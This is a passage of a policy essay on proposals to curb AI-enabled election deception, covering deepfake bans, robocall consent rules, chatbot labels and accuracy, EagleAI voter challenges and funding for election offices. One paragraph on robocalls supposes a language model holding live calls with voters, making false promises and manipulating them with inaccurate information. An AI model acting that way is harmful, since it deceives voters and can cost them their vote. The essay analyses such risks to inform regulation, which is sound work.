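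Panditharatne replies that deepfakes that threaten the right to vote would "likely enjoy a lower level of constitutional free speech protection" than those that damage a candidate's reputation. She does not cite a case for this in the brief, but there is some support for it in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a Supreme Court case about political clothing at polling places. The justices wrote in a footnote that they did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The remark was an aside and did not settle how such a law should be worded.

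The sponsors of the federal act rely on two older cases. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court recognised a compelling interest in protecting voters from confusion and undue influence. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), it wrote that false statements made knowingly or with reckless disregard of the truth "do not enjoy constitutional protection". The sponsors do not mention *Alvarez*, in which the leading opinion confined language like *Garrison*'s to cases about defamation, fraud and similar harms. Losing a vote because of a lie is a concrete harm of that sort, so the act's main ban looks defensible.

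Panditharatne's 2025 proposal on developers is more open to a First Amendment objection. It would apply to a developer who believed his chatbot's claims, and even the passage from *Garrison* leaves honest mistakes protected. Legislators could meet the objection by limiting liability to developers who at least recklessly disregarded whether the tool would give voters accurate information. The proposal would still cover someone who deliberately trained a voting guide on baseless claims.

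Courts have recently ruled against broad state bans on deepfakes. California's 2024 law, AB 2839, covered materially deceptive election content from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, and let almost anyone who received the content sue. The man who challenged the law had made a fake recording of Kamala Harris disparaging her own candidacy and described it as parody. A federal judge blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down in 2025. According to Powers Gardner and Cleland, the court found that the law also covered parody and satire, and that the state could have answered deceptive content with its own speech. Hawaii lost a similar case in January 2026.

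Her ban avoids several of these faults. It requires intent to keep people from voting, which a satirist would rarely have, and its 60-day period ends on Election Day. Goldberg recommends the same period, noting that with primaries and special elections, California's longer one could cover almost the whole year. Answering false speech with more speech also works less well when a fake fire appears two hours before the polls close. Powers Gardner and Cleland report that the California court suggested a narrow law on false statements about the mechanics of voting might survive.

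Some of her categories would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than others. An invented emergency at a named polling place is a factual lie about whether people can vote there. But "vulnerabilities" in voting machines are politically disputed, and an activist might use an altered video to illustrate a weakness he believes exists. The category on election workers also resembles AB 2839's ban on deepfakes of election officials, which Goldberg thinks probably violated the First Amendment because it singled out one type of public employee. Panditharatne's version is narrower, since it covers only false scenes of officials stopping people from voting, but no court has ruled on a ban like it.

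### Deception with and without AI

Powers Gardner and Cleland, writing on the day of the 2026 midterms, think legislators should stop basing election laws on technology. A narrow definition of AI lets a deceiver tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. They think using AI should not make lawful conduct unlawful or excuse otherwise unlawful conduct. For example, a rule against giving voters the wrong election date would apply equally to a cloned voice and a hired actor.

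Panditharatne largely agrees with her critics. In the Brennan Center brief, she wrote that the ban on faked scenes should extend to material made with Photoshop, computer-generated imagery and other computational tools. They both also want to punish lies about when, where and how to vote, require intent, and limit the rules to the period before an election.

Her ban still covers only depictions that are digitally created or altered. It would not apply if someone filmed performers in election workers' badges turning voters away, or posted genuine footage of an old fire and claimed it showed today's polling place, even though the deception is the same. This omission is serious because hostile actors were already returning to misdescribed footage in 2024. It would be simpler to prohibit all knowingly false depictions of obstacles to voting that are intended to keep people from voting, however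 they are made.

Powers Gardner and Cleland's proposal would also leave gaps. They want the law to focus on candidates, campaigns, political committees and paid consultants, and to exempt ordinary users who share or remix a clip. That focus fits Kramer, who was a consultant, but not Mackey, an influencer who had no such role. They would also require proof that the speaker knew the claim was false, which would leave the malicious chatbot developer with his defence. Panditharatne's case for a special rule is stronger here, because the developer, unlike someone who prints a false flyer, may not have read the false claim.

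### What the states have adopted

Twenty-nine states had election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. Courts had permanently blocked two other such laws, in California and Hawaii. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had counted 20 states with such laws in November 2024. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other states require disclosure when political ads use AI.

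We can learn little about Panditharatne's proposals from this growth, because most attention has gone to fakes of candidates. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, an advocacy group's list of state bills, defines election deepfakes as content showing a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, so a fake fire at a polling place does not count. Minnesota's ban likewise concerns deepfakes of candidates, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, although the state separately prohibits false voting information. Axios describes no state law that holds AI developers liable for false statements their tools make about voting.

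Legislators in Massachusetts have proposed something closer to a traditional deceptive practices law. *An Act to protect against election misinformation*, from Senator Mike Moore's office, would prohibit people from maliciously distributing deceptive information about the date, place or methods of voting in the 90 days before an election, if they intended to mislead voters. The bill would apply whether or not they used AI.

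Maryland has come closest to adopting one of her ideas. Its new law, in force since June 1, 2026, requires and authorises the state's elections administrator to act after a credible report of election misinformation, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. But Panditharatne wanted attorneys general to have a similar duty when election officials failed to correct a falsehood.

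## What rules did she want for robocalls, chatbots and voter challenges?

Panditharatne's other proposals would mostly regulate how people reach voters, whether or not what they say is false. Enforcing them would therefore seldom require proof of what a speaker knew or intended.

### Robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 limits calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice," but a caller might have argued that those limits did not cover cloned voices. In February 2024, shortly after the New Hampshire robocall, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The vote was unanimous, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Callers can still use AI voices, but the ruling confirmed that they must follow the existing rules on consent, which apply whether or not the message is true.

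In a Brennan Center brief published two months later, Panditharatne and colleagues describe "substantial loopholes" in those rules. A political group does not need consent to play an AI-voiced message to someone it calls on a home landline, because the FCC exempted noncommercial recorded calls to those lines, including political calls, in 1992. The group may call no more than three times in 30 days, and it must offer an automated way to opt out and keep a do-not-call list. The New Hampshire robocall would probably have failed the opt-out condition, since it only gave people someone else's phone number, but a more careful caller could meet all the conditions. Panditharatne and colleagues add that Americans over 65 are more likely to use landlines and are particularly vulnerable to deceptive voter suppression.

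The group can call the woman's grandson on his mobile only with his prior express consent, which he may have given without realising. Perhaps he entered his number on the group's website to get a ticket for a rally, and the page said the group would use it for election outreach. Callers often infer consent from that and can then use an AI voice, even if the page did not mention AI.

Panditharatne wanted lawmakers to require prior consent for political robocalls to landlines too. She also wanted consent to an AI voice to be specific, so the grandson's general agreement would no longer be enough. The caller would have to give clear notice that it would use AI, and the voter would have to show they understood.

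Her third remedy was to require phone carriers and device manufacturers to screen calls for AI voices and warn customers about them. This is the only remedy of the three that could help against a hoaxer who ignores the consent rules. However, the warning would show only that a voice was artificial, so it would flag a candidate who used AI to address voters honestly in Spanish but miss a hoaxer who hired a human impressionist. Software would also have to analyse the sound of private calls, which raises a privacy problem.

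In August 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a rule close to what she wanted on consent. When asking people for consent, callers would have had to tell them clearly that it would cover AI-generated calls. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts* (2024), the proposal also covered automatically sent texts with AI-generated content and made an exception for people who use AI to speak on the phone because of a disability. The FCC asked for views on technology that detects and blocks suspicious calls as they happen, but did not propose to require it.

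In comments published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), consumer groups strongly supported the proposal's extra layer of consent for some calls using generative AI but argued that many others did not need it. In February 2025, Panditharatne and her colleagues urged the FCC to finish the rule and make clear that it applied to political calls to mobile phones.

There is no sign that the FCC did so. Its draft order of September 2026, FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), still describes a general duty to obtain consent. The draft would also make it harder to withdraw that consent completely, because a caller told to stop could apply the request to one category of informational robocall and go on making others. The draft defines informational calls as those that are not advertising or telemarketing, which seems to include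 many political calls.

The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to relax the rules much further. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) describes the group's August 31 request to let any caller make noncommercial political calls to mobiles in a recorded or AI voice without prior consent, under the same conditions as such calls to landlines. The group argued that the present rules restrict political speech and that AI calls would help groups reach voters in more languages. It also noted that the FCC already exempts some calls to mobiles about package deliveries. The petition was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterms.

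Panditharatne and the Club for Growth both object to treating landlines and mobiles differently, but she would extend mobile users' protection to landline users, while the Club for Growth would remove it. Her position is stronger if the main concern is deception, because the consent rule has helped to punish people who lied to voters. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports that in 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The two men faced criminal charges and had to pay about $5.1 million under the phone law. If political callers no longer needed consent, a hoaxer who met the remaining conditions would be liable only under laws about the message's content, which are harder to enforce.

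Panditharatne told Swenson that the change would also carry a newer risk, because callers could use a large language model to hold live conversations. The system might make false promises about a candidate or manipulate the voter with inaccurate or incomplete information. A journalist or election official who obtains one copy of a recording can correct it for everyone who heard it, but a live system may tell each voter something different, and often nobody else will know what it said.

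### Chatbots

A chatbot can mislead voters because someone designed it to, or because it makes mistakes. Panditharatne wanted to hold developers liable for deliberate deception and require campaigns to label the chatbots they use. She looked mainly to the AI companies to address mistakes.

In the 2024 brief, she proposed labels for four uses of AI by campaigns, political committees and people they pay:

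- bots that pose as human
- live conversations with voters, online or by phone
- messages sent with little human supervision
- messages aimed at voters on the basis of demographic or behavioural data

The February 2025 report narrowed the labeling requirement to bots that pose as humans on social media and systems that converse with voters. That makes the rule easier to enforce, because outsiders can check whether a program replies to voters but would need a campaign's internal records to learn how closely staff supervised its messages. The label would have to say in plain language that the voter was dealing with AI or a bot. Even a bot account that only "liked" a campaign's posts would need a label.

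Labels are easier to defend under the First Amendment than bans because they leave people free to speak, but they also do less. If a campaign's chatbot tells a student that the candidate will cancel her debts, she learns from the label that a machine made the promise, but not whether the candidate has such a policy. Hostile groups are unlikely to label anything. Panditharatne and her colleagues acknowledge, in discussing deepfakes, that people can miss or remove a label.

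Supporters of Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman who ran against Biden in the 2024 primaries, commissioned a chatbot imitating him from a developer that used OpenAI's technology. The bot told users that it was AI, so it would probably have satisfied a labelling law, but OpenAI suspended the developer because its rules forbade chatbots that impersonate candidates. The Just Security article praises the decision as an example of a company holding outside developers to its rules.

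California already has a law similar to part of her proposal. Since July 2019, the state has banned using an undisclosed bot online to deceive people in order to influence their vote. The law applies to anyone, while her rule would apply only to campaigns and similar groups. But the law requires an intent to mislead, which her rule would not, and it doesn't cover phone calls. Most state laws on AI in political advertising were written for fake images and recordings and would seldom cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

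Panditharatne set out her demands on AI companies in her TIME essay. Two months earlier, at the Munich Security Conference, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others had promised "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI content in elections. She thought phrases such as "where appropriate and technically feasible" let them do very little. The agreement also covered only intentional deception, although a voter given the wrong election date can lose her vote even if nobody meant to deceive her.

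She credited OpenAI with going further than some of its competitors. It had banned using its tools to spread falsehoods about when and how to vote, and it planned to put digital codes in its images so that others could identify them. But she wanted its rules to explicitly cover other familiar lies, such as fake scenes of officials interfering with the count, invented faults in voting machines and baseless claims of widespread fraud. She also wanted local election officials to have a direct channel to OpenAI's staff, since voting procedures differ from county to county and can change at short notice.

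Panditharatne's most important demand was that OpenAI set and enforce stricter terms for any outside developer whose product people might use to look up voting information. These developers build OpenAI's models into their own products, so a voter might ask a search engine a question and get an answer from an OpenAI model without knowing it. WIRED had reported in December 2023 that Microsoft's Copilot, which used OpenAI's technology, gave wrong answers about elections. Her proposal would make OpenAI responsible for policing these products, which it can do by cutting off customers who break the terms.

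OpenAI has no such control over models that anyone can download and alter. In February 2024, the Just Security article called on companies such as Meta and Stability AI to stop developing and distributing these open models until they could prevent misuse. Meta released another open model, Llama 3, that April. In TIME, Panditharatne acknowledged that action by a few companies would not be enough while such models were available, and argued that this was a reason to legislate.

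Chatbots have become much more accurate on voting questions since then. She cited an early 2024 study by AI Democracy Projects and Proof News, which tested leading models including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. Expert raters judged about half the answers inaccurate. The audit that Bode and Groome cited in 2026 found far fewer errors, though the studies used different questions and standards, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

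The 5 to 8 per cent error rate in the 2026 audit is still high for voting information. If 10,000 people in a county each asked one question, between 500 and 800 would get a wrong answer. Some of the errors would be harmless, but a wrong registration deadline could keep someone from voting. The simplest precaution would be for chatbots to also send people to their county's official election site, though this works only if the chatbot can tell the official site from a copy.

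### Voter challenges

Most states allow voter challenges, and activists were filing them in large numbers before they had AI. In Georgia, a handful of activists challenged nearly 100,000 registrations around the 2022 election. One group challenged 37,000 people in a county with about 562,000 registered voters, and officials there had to check thousands of registrations in the months before the vote.

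EagleAI speeds up this work. The program compares voter rolls with other records, including funeral home obituaries, business addresses, land-use codes, health department information and prison data. When it finds a registration that looks suspicious, the user can prepare a challenge form in a few clicks. According to one demonstration, it can also store the forms until the last day for filing, which would leave officials little time to check them.

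This kind of matching produces errors because the records often do not identify people precisely. An obituary for Robert Jones may lead the program to flag his son, who has the same name and address. Typos and outdated records cause other false matches. EagleAI's makers reply that it uses AI and several levels of matching, and can select the matches with the "highest tier confidence". That may reduce mistaken identity, but a correct match can still be misleading. For example, a woman who lives above her shop has a business address, but she is entitled to vote from it. Georgia's elections director said that EagleAI "draws inaccurate conclusions" and presents them as evidence of wrongdoing.

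Panditharatne wanted states to accept a private challenge only if the challenger had firsthand knowledge that the voter might be ineligible. Database matches would not count, whether or not AI was used to make them, and bots could not file challenges. This would stop mass challenges almost entirely, since nobody has firsthand knowledge of 37,000 people. It would also exclude some accurate matches, such as a voter correctly matched to a death notice. Election officials are better placed to follow those up because they have fuller records and must obey federal limits on removing voters.

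Officials may use similar software themselves. At least one county election board voted in December 2023 to buy EagleAI to help identify voters for possible removal. For official use, Panditharatne and her colleagues proposed minimum standards for accuracy and data quality, regular independent audits, and human review of every AI-assisted decision to remove a voter. Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software. The report warns that election workers may defer too much to programs that check signatures on postal ballots, and people reviewing voter removals could do the same.

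Activists later used EagleAI to file voter challenges during the 2024 election. Panditharatne and her colleagues call these challenges meritless but do not say how many voters lost their registration as a result.

### Election offices

Some of her proposals need no new offence or restriction on speech. One is that election offices move their websites to .gov addresses, which hoaxers cannot easily obtain. The protection works only if voters know what the address means, so she wanted offices to explain it to them.

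She also wanted election offices to correct common rumours before they spread, a practice known as prebunking. It suits false claims about voting because the same ones return at every election. For example, an office that expects the rumour about immigration officers at polling places can publish the facts in several languages weeks earlier. For new falsehoods, she recommended that offices keep an up-to-date rumour-control page, prepare a crisis plan and build contacts in communities that official messages often miss. These contacts can reach people who hear a rumour in a private messaging group and may never visit the county's website.

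Panditharatne and her colleagues estimated that a nationwide campaign to educate voters about AI would cost $126 million. They based the figure on the $65 million in private grants that 23 states spent on informing voters during the pandemic in 2020. Congress gave states $805 million for election security in the four years to 2020, but only about a quarter as much in the next four.

The report relied heavily on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that runs the .gov system. Before the 2024 election, CISA had run thousands of security assessments and training sessions for election offices, some of which covered generative AI. The report recommended more funding for this work. In February 2025, the month the report came out, CISA suspended its election security work for an internal review. The federal government also stopped funding the Elections Infrastructure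 Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which election officials used to warn each other of threats.

These cuts leave more of the work to the states, and most local election offices have little or no cybersecurity expertise. By the time of the report, at least seven states had set up programmes to send them experts. Illinois spends about $1.1 million a year on ten specialists who support 102 counties. Panditharatne and her colleagues estimate that similar help nationwide would cost about $34 million a year, less than a fifth of what political groups spent promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms.
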